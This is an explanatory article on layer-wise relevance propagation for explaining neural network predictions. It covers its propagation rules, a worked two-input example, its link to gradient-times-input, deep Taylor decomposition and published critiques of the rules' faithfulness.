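# Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) and why it needs custom rules for each type of layer

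## What does layer-wise relevance propagation compute?

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) explains a single prediction of a neural network. It takes the score the network computed for an input, such as the score for "castle" given a photograph, and divides it among the neurons that fed the output. It then divides each neuron's share among the neurons below, and continues until every pixel has a share. The share of a neuron or input feature is called its relevance. *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) introduced the method for image classifiers. Later researchers extended it to recurrent networks, which process sequences step by step, and to the Transformers behind today's language models.

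LRP's formula for dividing a score depends on the operation the score passes through, so a programmer who wants to use LRP on a new kind of network has usually had to write a new backward computation for it. How much of this work is necessary depends on what the formulas do, and the simplest ones do less than one might expect.

LRP is an attribution method, which means it takes a trained network, an input and one chosen output, and returns a number for each input feature indicating how much that feature contributed to the output. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) defines attribution this way. People usually display the numbers as a heatmap, with red for features that raised the output and blue for features that lowered it.

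The most direct way to get such numbers is occlusion, which blanks out one patch of the input at a time, reruns the network, and records how much the output changes. Occlusion needs a new run for every patch, whereas LRP gets all its numbers from one forward pass and one backward pass. Samek, Montavon and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond*, timed both methods on VGG-16, an image classifier with 16 layers, and got about 204 explanations per second from LRP and 2.4 from occlusion.

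### Networks, gradients and hooks

A neural network computes its output in layers. In the plainest kind of layer, each neuron multiplies the numbers coming from the layer below by a set of weights, adds up the products, adds a constant known as the bias, and applies a simple nonlinear function to the total. The result is the neuron's activation. Write aᵢ for the activation of neuron i in the lower layer, wᵢⱼ for the weight on the connection from i to j, and bⱼ for the bias of j. The two steps are then

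zⱼ = Σᵢ aᵢwᵢⱼ + bⱼ

aⱼ = ReLU(zⱼ) = max(0, zⱼ)

The rectified linear unit (ReLU) leaves a positive total unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero, making the neuron inactive. Training sets the weights and biases, which then stay the same while the activations vary with the input.

A classifier computes one raw score, called a logit, for each class. A softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each result by their total. LRP normally explains a logit. In Montavon's *Tutorial* (2016), VGG-16 gives a photograph of a castle a score of 11.0 for "castle" and 9.5 for "church", among 1,000 classes. To explain the "castle" score, LRP keeps the 11.0, sets the other 999 scores to zero, and starts from these values.

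*Not Just a Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016), which presents a related method called DeepLIFT, gives one reason for stopping short of the probability. Suppose two inputs, each equal to 100, feed a sigmoid, an S-shaped function that maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. Either input alone would push the output almost to 1. If the output is divided between them, each input gets about half the credit it would get alone, even though each still adds its full 100 to the sum that enters the sigmoid.

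Running a network from input to output is the forward pass. Training also needs a backward pass, which computes gradients, the derivatives of the output with respect to every earlier number, by multiplying local derivatives along the way (the chain rule). Programmers rarely write the backward pass by hand, because frameworks such as PyTorch and TensorFlow use automatic differentiation, which records the forward pass as a graph and then goes through it in reverse. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) describes this graph as having a node for each operation and edges running from outputs towards inputs. The framework already has a derivative for each standard operation, so programmers can combine these operations in new ways without writing a new backward pass. LRP also runs backward through the network, but it uses its own rules to divide up relevance scores, and automatic differentiation doesn't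 provide those rules.

The comparison with other methods uses two more programming terms. A module is a named building block of a model in one of these frameworks, such as a linear layer. A hook is a function that the programmer attaches to a module, and it runs whenever the forward or backward pass reaches that module. Some hooks only copy a value for later use. Others replace the value, which is more invasive because every later step of the pass uses the replacement.

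### The parts of a Transformer

A Transformer cuts its input into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or patches of an image, and keeps a vector of numbers for each. Every layer computes an update to these vectors and adds it to what was there before; the addition is a residual connection. Normalisation steps rescale the vectors along the way. The usual one, LayerNorm, subtracts the mean of a vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation. Information moves between tokens through attention. Three linear maps turn each token's vector into a query, a key and a value, and stacking these over all tokens gives the matrices Q, K and V. The layer then computes

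A = softmax(QKᵀ/√d)

O = AV

where d is the length of a query or key vector. The matrix A is the attention map: each row holds non-negative weights that add up to one, and they set how much one token draws on every other. The output O is the corresponding mixture of values. An ordinary layer multiplies activations by fixed weights, but both factors of AV change with the input. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) names this, together with the input-dependent mean and variance in LayerNorm, as the place where the bookkeeping of LRP breaks down in Transformers.

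### Dividing a score in proportion

The output of a linear model is easy to divide among its inputs. If f(x) = Σᵢ wᵢxᵢ + b, the output already contains one term per input, so the natural contribution of input i is wᵢxᵢ. Samek, Arras and colleagues start from this case in *Explaining the Decisions of Convolutional and Recurrent Neural Networks* and distinguish contribution from sensitivity. The output's sensitivity to input i is wᵢ, which is the same for every example. The contribution wᵢxᵢ is large only if the feature is present in the particular example and the model uses it.

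A deep network is not a sum over its inputs. But each neuron, up to the point where its nonlinear function applies, is a sum over the neurons below it. Bach and colleagues divide the score at each neuron as one would in a linear model, and chain the divisions together. Their bookkeeping has two conditions. The shares that a neuron hands down must add up to its own relevance, and the relevance of a neuron is the sum of all the shares that reach it from above. If both hold everywhere, the total never changes on the way down:

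f(x) = … = Σⱼ Rⱼ = Σᵢ Rᵢ = … = total relevance of the inputs

Rⱼ is the relevance of neuron j in one layer, and Rᵢ is the relevance of neuron i in the layer below. Total relevance is the same in both layers, a property called conservation. *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (Montavon, Samek and Müller, 2017) compares this to Kirchhoff's law for electric current, under which the current flowing into a junction equals the current flowing out.

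Conservation alone does not determine how to divide the score. Bach and colleagues define LRP as a set of constraints that many different algorithms can satisfy. They give an example of a bad algorithm that meets the conservation constraint, which divides the output in proportion to the absolute size of each contribution. Every input then gets the same sign as the output, so a feature that lowered the score looks like one that supported it.

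Their basic rule, now known as LRP-0, keeps the signs:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (aᵢwᵢⱼ / zⱼ) · Rⱼ

The numerator aᵢwᵢⱼ is what neuron i added to neuron j's total during the forward pass, and the denominator zⱼ is that total, including the bias. Neuron i receives the fraction aᵢwᵢⱼ/zⱼ of neuron j's relevance, and the sum over j adds up the shares from every neuron that i feeds. The nonlinear function does not appear in the formula because the relevance of a neuron's activation passes unchanged to the sum inside it. An inactive ReLU neuron has no relevance to pass down, because the rule in the layer above multiplies its share by its activation, which is zero.

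A sum of positive and negative numbers can land very close to zero, and then the fractions explode. Take a neuron with two inputs that contribute 10 and −9.99. The total is 0.01, so LRP-0 hands the first input 1,000 times the neuron's relevance and the second −999 times. Bach and colleagues therefore offer a second version with a small positive number ε, the stabiliser, in the denominator:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ aᵢwᵢⱼ / (zⱼ + ε·sign(zⱼ)) · Rⱼ

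The factor sign(zⱼ) is 1 if zⱼ is zero or positive and −1 if it is negative, so ε always moves the denominator away from zero. This rule is called LRP-ε and is still commonly used for the linear layers of Transformers, as in *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025).

The stabiliser removes some relevance, so conservation is no longer exact. Without biases, each neuron loses a fraction ε/(|zⱼ| + ε) of its relevance, and *Explaining Hyperbolic Neural Networks via Geometry-Aware Relevance Propagation* (2026) gives this formula. A neuron with a large total loses almost none. If ε is 1, the neuron with the total of 0.01 loses 99 per cent of its relevance, and its two inputs get about 9.9 and −9.9 times that relevance instead of 1,000 and −999. Users often consider the loss a benefit, because a neuron whose inputs nearly cancel is an unreliable indicator of what mattered.

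### A network small enough to work by hand

Take a network with two inputs, two hidden neurons (neurons between input and output) and no biases:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)

h₂ = ReLU(2x₁ − 0.5x₂)

y = 2h₁ − h₂

For the input x = (1, 2), the first hidden neuron has the value 1 + 2 = 3 and the second has the value 2 − 1 = 1. The output is 2·3 − 1 = 5.

LRP-0 starts with a relevance of 5 at the output, which is the sum of contributions of 6 from h₁ and −1 from h₂. These contributions are 6/5 and −1/5 of the total, and multiplying these fractions by 5 gives relevances of 6 and −1. At the output, the rule therefore returns the contributions unchanged. The absolute-value scheme would have given about 4.29 and 0.71, which also add up to 5, but h₂ would have received a small positive relevance even though it lowers the output.

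The next step divides the relevance of h₁, which is 6, and of h₂, which is −1, between x₁ and x₂. x₁ contributed 1 and x₂ contributed 2 to h₁'s total of 3, so x₁ receives a third of the 6, which is 2, and x₂ receives two thirds, which is 4. x₁ contributed 2 and x₂ contributed −1 to h₂'s total of 1, so the relevance of −1 is multiplied by 2 for x₁, giving −2, and by −1 for x₂, giving +1.

| Hidden neuron | Its relevance | Share of x₁ | Share of x₂ |
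|---|---|---|---|
| h₁ | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| h₂ | −1 | −2 | 1 |
| Total | 5 | 0 | 5 |

Every row adds up, and so does the last line: the input relevances are 0 and 5, and the output was 5.

Adding a bias of 1 to the first hidden neuron gives h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + 1) = 4. The output rises to 2·4 − 1 = 7, and the hidden relevances become 8 and −1. Of the 4 in h₁, x₁ contributes 1, x₂ contributes 2 and the bias contributes 1, so the relevance of 8 splits into 2 for x₁, 4 for x₂ and 2 for the bias. h₂ still passes −2 to x₁ and +1 to x₂. The inputs therefore receive 0 and 5 as before, which is 2 less than the output. The remaining 2 stays with the bias, which is not an input feature and has no lower layer to pass relevance to.

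Bach and colleagues describe this as relevance that the bias absorbs. Their general formula gives the same result, since a neuron passes down its relevance times (1 − bⱼ/zⱼ), here 8·(1 − 1/4) = 6. They also allow the user to spread the bias's share over the inputs. Spreading it evenly would change the relevances of x₁ and x₂ from 0 and 5 to 1 and 6 and restore conservation, but it would also attribute to these inputs a constant that the network adds regardless of their values. Most accounts don't redistribute the bias's share, and describe relevance as conserved except for what biases and stabilisers absorb.

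### Positive, negative and zero relevance

A feature's relevance is positive if its present value counted towards the score being explained, and negative if it counted against it. The sign always depends on which class is being explained. In the heatmap that Montavon computes for "castle", the outline of the castle is positive, while a traffic sign and a roof at the left of the picture are negative. If he had started from the score for "street sign", which was also fairly high, the traffic sign might well have been positive.

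Relevance can also change sign as LRP passes it from the output back to the inputs. In the worked network, x₂ has a negative weight into h₂, and h₂ has a negative weight into the output. The input x₂ therefore raises y by lowering h₂, and LRP-0 assigns it a relevance of +1 for this effect.

A relevance of zero is the hardest to interpret. *What is relevant in a text document?*, which applies LRP to text classifiers, describes an input with neither positive nor negative relevance as "rather uninvolved". That is right for a word that feeds only inactive neurons, but any input whose value is zero also gets zero relevance, because the rule multiplies by the input. The encoding of the data therefore matters. A black background can never receive relevance under LRP-0 if black pixels have the value 0, but it can if they have the value −1, as in Montavon's images of handwritten digits.

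In the worked network, x₁ gets zero relevance for a different reason. It adds 2 to the output through h₁ and subtracts 2 through h₂, so the two contributions cancel. They still cancel when x₁ changes slightly. If x₁ rises from 1 to 1.1, h₁ rises by 0.1 and h₂ rises by 0.2. Their output weights are 2 and −1, so the output stays at exactly 5.

Removing x₁ altogether, however, does change the output. With x = (0, 2), h₁ is 2 and the total inside h₂ is −1, which ReLU turns into 0, so the output is 4. Occlusion therefore assigns x₁ a value of 1, while LRP-0 assigns it 0. The methods differ because h₂ switches off once x₁ drops below 0.5, and any further decrease in x₁ lowers h₁ without an offsetting change in h₂.

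Both numbers are correct because they measure different things. LRP-0 divides up the output of a single run, with the same neurons active, whereas occlusion compares two different runs. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, warn against reading attributions as causal effects, and x₁ is a simple example of the danger. This difference also complicates testing LRP, since the usual tests remove features and measure how the output changes.

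### The same numbers from an ordinary gradient

There is a much older and simpler way to get 0 and 5. Differentiate the output of the worked network with respect to its inputs. Both hidden neurons are active, so

∂y/∂x₁ = 2·1 − 2 = 0

∂y/∂x₂ = 2·1 + 0.5 = 2.5

Multiplying each derivative by its input gives 0·1 = 0 and 2.5·2 = 5. This attribution is called gradient×input, and it takes a line or two of code in any framework with automatic differentiation. Adding the bias to h₁ changes neither derivative, so gradient×input still gives 0 and 5 for the network with output 7, again the same as LRP-0.

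The agreement is not a coincidence of the example. Shrikumar and colleagues gave a short proof in 2016, and it goes through layer by layer. The claim is that under LRP-0 the relevance of every neuron equals its activation times the derivative of the output with respect to that activation:

Rⱼ = aⱼ · ∂y/∂aⱼ

At the output this holds trivially, because the relevance there is y and the derivative of y with respect to itself is 1. Suppose it holds for all neurons j of some layer. If neuron j is active, ReLU has left its total alone, so aⱼ = zⱼ, and dividing the relevance by zⱼ leaves just the derivative ∂y/∂aⱼ, which is also ∂y/∂zⱼ because an active ReLU has a slope of 1. If neuron j is inactive, its relevance is zero, and so is the derivative that passes through it. Put this into the rule for the layer below:

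Rᵢ = Σⱼ aᵢwᵢⱼ · (Rⱼ/zⱼ) = aᵢ · Σⱼ wᵢⱼ · ∂y/∂zⱼ = aᵢ · ∂y/∂aᵢ

The last step uses the chain rule, so the claim also holds one layer further down. Repeating the argument down to the input shows that relevance there equals gradient×input.

The proof holds only if the denominator includes the bias, because otherwise zⱼ would not equal aⱼ. Shrikumar and colleagues state this condition as an assumption. The proof applies to convolutions, which are linear layers with shared weights. It also applies to max-pooling layers, which keep only the largest of a group of numbers, as long as the relevance goes to the number that was kept.

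Under LRP-0, a ReLU neuron with a tiny total has a correspondingly tiny relevance, so the small factors cancel when the relevance is divided by the total. The exploding shares of 1,000 and −999 therefore multiply a very small relevance. The remaining problem is the numerical hazard of carrying out the division, which gradient×input avoids because it never divides.

Montavon and colleagues derive gradient×input in another way for a ReLU network without biases. Such a network is linear on the region around the input, and scaling the input by any positive factor scales the output by the same factor. The products of gradient and input therefore add up to the output, so gradient×input conserves relevance in these networks just as LRP-0 does. With biases, the totals from both methods fall short of the output by the same amount, which is the sum of each bias times the derivative of the output with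 respect to it. In the worked network that is 1·2 = 2, the amount the bias absorbed.

Ancona and colleagues extend the comparison beyond ReLU. For a network of linear layers and an arbitrary nonlinear function f, they prove that LRP-ε, with ε vanishingly small, computes the input times a modified gradient that uses the ratio f(z)/z in place of the slope f′(z) at every nonlinearity. For ReLU, the ratio and the slope are equal. For tanh, an S-shaped function that passes through the origin, the ratio is the average slope between 0 and z, which is reasonable to propagate. The ratio is unsuitable for a sigmoid, which equals 0.5 at 0, because it becomes enormous as z approaches zero. On classifiers of handwritten digits built with sigmoid or softplus functions (softplus is a smooth version of ReLU that is also above zero at the origin), they found that LRP-ε failed to produce meaningful attributions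 and concentrated the values on a few features.

A non-negligible stabiliser also breaks the equality. The slope of 1 at an active ReLU neuron becomes z/(z + ε), which is close to 1 for a strongly active neuron and small for a weakly active one. In the worked network without biases, set ε to 1 in the hidden layer, a value exaggerated to keep the arithmetic simple. The shares from h₁ shrink from 2 and 4 to 1.5 and 3, and those from h₂ shrink from −2 and 1 to −1 and 0.5. The shares from h₂ shrink by a larger proportion, so the two shares reaching x₁ no longer cancel, and its relevance rises from 0 to 0.5. The relevance of x₂ is now 3.5, which brings the total to 4 instead of 5.

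A moderate ε can have a mild effect. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) used ε = 0.1 at every layer of a ReLU network on the chaotic three-variable Lorenz-63 system. The resulting importance scores resembled gradient×input but had a somewhat smoother distribution.

Using custom code to apply LRP-0 to every layer of a ReLU network gives the same result as multiplying the output of a standard gradient call by the input. LRP differs from this only where a rule departs from the gradient: where ε dampens weakly active neurons, where LRP-γ favours positive contributions over negative ones, or where an operation such as attention has a rule that doesn't follow from its derivative. If the custom code produces better explanations, the improvement must come from these departures.

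## Why does LRP use different rules in different layers?

On a ReLU network, LRP-0 gives the same numbers as gradient×input, so its heatmaps can be no better than the gradient, which is noisy in a deep image classifier. A ReLU network is linear inside each of many small regions of its input space, and each region has a different gradient. Sixt and Landgraf (2022), in *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition*, point out that the number of regions can grow exponentially with depth. A tiny change to an image can therefore move it into a region with a very different gradient while the output barely changes. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, compare the statistics of such gradients to noise, and this noise carries over to gradient×input.

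The fractions in LRP-0 cause the same problem. A neuron whose contributions nearly cancel, like the earlier example with 10 and −9.99, passes on far more positive and negative relevance than it received. The two amounts cancel in the total, but they can end up on different pixels and leave red and blue speckles. LRP-ε reduces the relevance that such neurons pass on. Most other rules change the fractions themselves.

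### Rules that favour positive contributions

LRP-γ gives extra weight to positive contributions:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ aᵢ(wᵢⱼ + γwᵢⱼ⁺) / Σₖ aₖ(wₖⱼ + γwₖⱼ⁺) · Rⱼ

Here wᵢⱼ⁺ is the weight if it is positive and zero otherwise, and the user chooses γ. Setting γ to 0 gives LRP-0. ReLU activations are never negative, so the rule multiplies every positive contribution by 1 + γ and leaves the negative ones unchanged. With γ = 1, contributions of 10 and −9.99 become 20 and −9.99, and the two inputs receive about 2 and −1 times the neuron's relevance. More generally, an active neuron without a bias has more positive than negative input, so the denominator is at least γ times the positive total. The positive shares therefore can't add up to more than (1 + γ)/γ times the neuron's relevance, which is 2 times for γ = 1 and 11 times for γ = 0.1.

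Bach and colleagues had already proposed a different remedy in 2015, the αβ-rule. It divides the positive and the negative contributions separately. Writing zᵢⱼ for aᵢwᵢⱼ, and zᵢⱼ⁺ and zᵢⱼ⁻ for its positive and negative parts,

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (α · zᵢⱼ⁺/Σₖzₖⱼ⁺ − β · zᵢⱼ⁻/Σₖzₖⱼ⁻) · Rⱼ

The user chooses α and β so that α − β = 1, which makes each neuron pass down exactly the relevance it received. A common choice is α = 2 and β = 1. Neither denominator mixes signs, so cancellation cannot bring either one close to zero. But the rule needs both positive and negative contributions. In the previous section's example network, h₁ has no negative contributions, and a program that sets the missing part to zero would return a total relevance of 15 for an output of 5.

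With α = 1 and β = 0 the negative part disappears and leaves the z⁺-rule, which divides a neuron's relevance among its positive contributions only:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ zᵢⱼ⁺/Σₖzₖⱼ⁺ · Rⱼ

The worked network shows how much the choice of rule affects the result. LRP-γ with γ = 1 changes h₁'s contribution to the output from 6 to 12 and leaves h₂'s at −1, so h₁ gets 12/11 of the output of 5 and h₂ gets −1/11. One layer down, both contributions to h₁ are positive, so the split stays at one third and two thirds. The contributions to h₂ change from 2 and −1 to 4 and −1, so x₁ gets 4/3 of h₂'s relevance and x₂ gets −1/3. The z⁺-rule is simpler because it gives h₂ nothing, and h₁ passes on the whole 5.

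| Rule in both layers | h₁ | h₂ | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | 6 | −1 | 0 | 5 |
| LRP-γ, γ = 1 | 5.45 | −0.45 | 1.21 | 3.79 |
| z⁺-rule | 5 | 0 | 1.67 | 3.33 |

Each pair of input relevances adds up to 5, so a user can't choose between the rules by checking conservation. The rules assign different relevances to x₁ because it raises the output through h₁ and lowers it through h₂, and they differ in whether they give the second effect full weight, reduced weight or none.

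### Pixels need a rule of their own

The z⁺-rule assumes inputs that are never negative. This is true behind a ReLU, but often false for pixels, which programmers tend to shift and rescale before the network sees them. Montavon, Bach and colleagues (2015), in *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition*, give two rules for the first layer. The w²-rule ignores the pixel values and divides relevance in proportion to the squared weights. The bounded-input rule, also called the box rule or zᴮ-rule, uses the lowest and highest values a pixel can take, lᵢ and hᵢ:

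Rᵢ = Σⱼ (xᵢwᵢⱼ − lᵢwᵢⱼ⁺ − hᵢwᵢⱼ⁻) / Σₖ(xₖwₖⱼ − lₖwₖⱼ⁺ − hₖwₖⱼ⁻) · Rⱼ

The numerator equals wᵢⱼ(xᵢ − lᵢ) for a positive weight and wᵢⱼ(xᵢ − hᵢ) for a negative weight. In both cases it is never negative, and it measures how far the pixel is from the value that would have contributed least to neuron j. A black pixel can therefore receive relevance for being dark, regardless of which number encodes black.

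Montavon and colleagues compared the w²-rule and the bounded-input rule on a small network that detects a handwritten digit placed beside a distractor, with pixels running from −0.5 for black to 1.5 for white. Both rules gave blurred heatmaps. Those from the w²-rule did not quite line up with the digit, while those from the bounded-input rule lined up with it and covered it completely.

### Composites

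A composite assigns different rules to different layers. Binder and colleagues use a typical composite for VGG-16, with LRP-0 in the dense layers next to the output, LRP-γ in the convolutional layers, and the bounded-input rule at the pixels. They decrease γ layer by layer from 1.0 to 0.01. In pooling layers, they divide relevance in proportion to squared activations, which spreads it more evenly than giving all of it to the largest activation.

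This order roughly matches each rule to the properties of its layers. Near the output, the same neurons contribute to many classes, and only the signs of their contributions distinguish one class from another, so a rule there should stay close to the function the network computes. LRP-ε, which some composites use in the middle layers, removes small and unreliable variations. In the lower layers, noise has built up and the neurons detect local shapes, so it makes sense to suppress cancellation and spread relevance over whole features. In the worked network, LRP-0 at the output followed by the z⁺-rule gives relevances of 1 and 4.

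This advice comes from experience. In *EVO-LRP*, Zhang, Santacruz and colleagues (2025) write that nobody has rigorously validated the intuitions behind it. Sixt and Landgraf complain that these intuitions rest on vague properties and leave the choice of rule to the user.

There is decent evidence that the choice of rules matters. In *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, Arras, Osman and Samek (2020) trained a network to answer questions about rendered images of simple shapes, such as "What material is the tiny cyan sphere?" Only one object is relevant to such a question and the background is uninformative, so they could measure what fraction of the relevance fell on the right object. Using the z⁺-rule in every layer placed an average of 80 per cent there, over the correctly answered questions from a set of 39,761. Switching to the bounded-input rule at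 the pixels raised the average to 85 per cent.

LRP-ε "performed very poorly" when used in every layer. Arras and colleagues set ε to 0.001, which makes the rule nearly the same as gradient×input, so their result suggests that departing from the gradient helps to locate the object. The results for composites gave less support to the usual advice. Composites with LRP-ε in the last three layers did no better than the z⁺-rule, and sometimes slightly worse, while those with LRP-ε in all the dense layers did worse throughout. Arras and colleagues picked the best variant of each method on the benchmark itself, so the 85 per cent is somewhat inflated, as are the scores of the methods they compared LRP with.

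Zhang and colleagues used a search algorithm to choose the settings for each layer. They applied one rule throughout VGG-16 but let its parameters vary from layer to layer. Using 64 ImageNet images, they tuned these parameters with an evolutionary strategy that kept and mutated the best-scoring settings. Their tuned αβ-rule gave explanations that changed much less than LRP-0's when they slightly perturbed the image, scoring 0.27 against 1.16 (lower is steadier).

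The search optimised the same metrics used in the evaluation, so an improvement is unsurprising. The faithfulness scores are also hard to interpret, because the paper defines them as absolute correlations, which cannot exceed 1, yet reports a score of 1.46. Steadiness is not necessarily good either, since an explanation that ignored half the network might be very steady, and there is reason to think that this family of rules does something similar.

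### Deep Taylor decomposition

The usual theoretical justification for the rules is deep Taylor decomposition, which Montavon and colleagues introduced. It starts from the first-order Taylor expansion, which approximates a function by a linear one around a reference point x̃ (the literature calls it a root point):

f(x) ≈ f(x̃) + Σᵢ ∂f/∂xᵢ(x̃) · (xᵢ − x̃ᵢ)

The sum has one term per input. If f(x̃) = 0 at the reference point, these terms add up to the whole output, so each can serve as its input's relevance. For a photograph of a building, the reference point could be the same photograph with the building blurred out. Finding such a point for an entire network takes a slow search that may fail, so the expansion is done one neuron at a time, where the search is trivial.

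Take a neuron j whose relevance is proportional to its activation. Start from the actual inputs and move along some direction v until the neuron's total falls to zero. That is the reference point. The neuron is linear along the way, so the expansion is exact, and input i receives

wᵢⱼvᵢ / Σₖwₖⱼvₖ · Rⱼ

Each propagation rule corresponds to a direction. An example is the second hidden neuron of the worked network, h₂ = ReLU(2x₁ − 0.5x₂), which has the value 1 at the input (1, 2).

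| How the inputs move | Reference point | Share of x₁ | Share of x₂ | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All shrink towards zero at the same rate | (0, 0) | 2 | −1 | LRP-0 |
| Those with positive weights shrink twice as fast | (0.33, 1.33) | 1.33 | −0.33 | LRP-γ, γ = 1 |
| Only those with positive weights shrink | (0.5, 2) | 1 | 0 | z⁺-rule |
| By the shortest route | (0.53, 2.12) | 0.94 | 0.06 | w²-rule |

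In this theory, the choice of rule then depends on which reference points are possible inputs to the layer. For h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂), the nearest reference point to (1, 2) is (−0.5, 0.5). A pixel might have the value −0.5, but the output of a ReLU can't be negative. The z⁺-rule only shrinks inputs towards zero, so its reference point stays within the permitted range. This reasoning gives the w²-rule for unrestricted inputs, the z⁺-rule for hidden layers and the bounded-input rule for pixels.

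The derivation is still incomplete, because a hidden neuron's relevance comes from the layers above and need not be proportional to its activation. Montavon and colleagues show that if the layer above used the z⁺-rule, the relevance is the activation times a positive factor that depends only weakly on the activations. They treat this factor as a constant and repeat the step one layer down. Their derivation therefore requires the z⁺-rule in every layer but the first. It doesn't cover a composite with LRP-0 at the top, since LRP-0 can give a neuron negative relevance, as it does with h₂.

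### Does the derivation justify the rules?

Sixt and Landgraf argue that it does not, mainly because of the reference points. They prove that if each layer's reference point stays fixed while the layer's input changes slightly, the whole recursive procedure reduces to the gradient times the distance from the reference point. With a reference point of zero, this is gradient×input, the method the theory was meant to improve on. If the reference point moves with the input, its derivative enters the relevance of the next layer down. The theory puts no limit on that derivative, so a suitable choice of reference points can produce any explanation.

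In practice, people avoid such perverse reference points by using a handful of fixed directions like those in the table, and the constant-factor approximation drops the troublesome derivative. But the justification then depends on that approximation, which comes without a bound on its error. Montavon and colleagues observe that a method giving all the relevance to the first pixel of every image would meet their two formal requirements, conservation and positivity. A heatmap therefore isn't trustworthy just because a Taylor expansion can produce its rule, though this doesn't mean that the z⁺-rule or LRP-γ gives bad heatmaps.

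Their other objection is that a Taylor expansion of a ReLU network is exact only if the reference point lies in the same linear region as the input. They prove that working layer by layer does not enlarge the permitted region, and then check whether the standard rules choose reference points inside it. On a random, untrained network with three layers of ten neurons, only 38.7 per cent of the reference points for LRP-γ with γ = 1 had the same gradient as the input. They claim only that the rules don't guarantee a valid reference point, which one counterexample is enough to show. The experiment doesn't measure how often the rules fail in a trained image classifier, although failures would presumably be more common with more regions.

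### Rules that lose track of the upper layers

A more damaging criticism is that the z⁺-rule can give different classes the same heatmap. Suppose we add a second class to the worked network, with the score y′ = h₁ − h₂, which is 2 for the same input. LRP-0 gives the inputs relevances of −1 and 3 for y′, compared with 0 and 5 for y. The z⁺-rule gives 0.67 and 1.33 for y′, in the same proportion as its 1.67 and 3.33 for y. Heatmaps usually show relevance scaled to its largest value, so the two classes would have identical heatmaps. The classes differ in how strongly h₂ counts against them relative to h₁, and the z⁺-rule discards this difference.

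*When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2019) analyses a further problem, caused by depth. The z⁺-rule for one layer can be written as a matrix in which each column lists the fractions of relevance that one upper neuron passes to the neurons below. Explaining a deep network means multiplying these matrices, none of which has a negative entry. If in every layer one neuron splits its relevance 0.7 to 0.3 and the other 0.4 to 0.6, then after two layers the splits are 0.61 to 0.39 and 0.52 to 0.48. After four layers they are 0.575 to 0.425 and 0.567 to 0.433, so the result is almost the same whichever of the two top neurons held the relevance.

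Sixt and colleagues prove that this happens in general. If a sequence of non-negative matrices approaches a limit in which no column is zero and no two columns are orthogonal, their infinite product converges to a matrix of rank 1, whose columns are all multiples of one another. Once the product has rank 1, the layers above can change the scale of the heatmap but not its pattern. Real networks have finitely many layers, and convolutions slow the convergence because distant neurons share no inputs, so the theorem doesn't determine how severe the effect is in practice.

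They therefore measured convergence on 200 ImageNet images with VGG-16 and ResNet-50, a 50-layer classifier with residual connections. The z⁺-rule converged on both networks. In one example, its maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" on the same photograph differed by only 0.000371, with each map scaled to run from 0 to 1. The αβ-rule with α = 2 and β = 1 also converged, even though it keeps some negative relevance. Larger values of α and β prevented convergence but made the maps noisy.

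The best evidence that the signs cause the convergence comes from DeepLIFT, the only modified backward pass they tested that did not converge. DeepLIFT lets positive and negative relevance mix. When they kept the two separate, DeepLIFT converged too.

This makes the choice of rules seem like a trade-off, since negative relevance carries both the noise and the information that distinguishes the classes. Composites are a compromise, and according to Sixt and Landgraf, Kohlbrenner and others found in 2020 that using the z⁺-rule in the convolutional layers and LRP-0 in the dense ones restored sensitivity to the class. But Sixt and Landgraf add that the convolutional layers still produce an almost fixed pattern, which the dense layers can only brighten or dim region by region. If the last convolutional layer has 8 by 8 positions, the class can affect the heatmap only at that resolution.

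### The randomisation check and its critics

In 2018, Adebayo and others proposed testing explanation methods by replacing a model's trained weights with random ones, starting at the output and working down, and comparing the heatmaps before and after. A method that explains the model should give a different heatmap once the weights are randomised. Sixt and colleagues ran the test and found that LRP with the z⁺-rule failed it, as did most other methods that modify the backward pass. Randomising the last layer sometimes flipped the sign of the map but otherwise left it unchanged.

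Binder and colleagues reply that the test is a poor measure of quality. They noticed that several LRP variants score badly on it, yet clearly beat the gradient, gradient×input and a path-averaged version of gradient×input on another test, which blurs parts of the image and tracks how the output changes. They offer two explanations for this mismatch.

One problem is how the test measures similarity. It usually compares heatmaps with the structural similarity index, which includes the covariance between the two images. Two maps of unrelated noise have a covariance of zero, so they count as very different. Binder and colleagues prove that, among maps with given average values and no negative covariance, uncorrelated noise gets the best possible expected score. A method that produces noisy heatmaps, as gradients do, can therefore pass simply because of the noise.

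Randomising the top of a network also leaves the bottom intact. If the lower layers don't respond to a patch of plain grass, the layers above can't either, so a faithful explanation should give the grass no relevance before or after the randomisation. When VGG-16 was randomised above layer 12, the lake surface, skin and grass in the images stayed irrelevant. In ResNet-34, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, residual connections carry the signal around a randomised layer, and the scores for the 1,000 classes stayed correlated with the original ones.

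Both points seem right, and they show that the test shouldn't be used to rank methods, but they don't justify the z⁺-rule. The argument about grass covers only features that the lower layers don't respond to. Those layers do respond to a cat's face and a spaniel's face, and a faithful explanation of "cat" should treat these features differently from an explanation of "spaniel". The VGG-16 experiment also used the composite with LRP-0 in the dense layers, so it provides little evidence about applying the z⁺-rule in every layer.

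The same distinction resolves an apparent conflict with CLEVR-XAI, where the z⁺-rule did so well. Arras and colleagues inferred from their result that convergence might matter only in networks much deeper than their own 12-layer one. Sixt and Landgraf trained the same kind of network and explained 1,000 answers with the z⁺-rule. The heatmaps looked the same when they explained a wrong answer instead, but changing the question moved the relevance to other objects.

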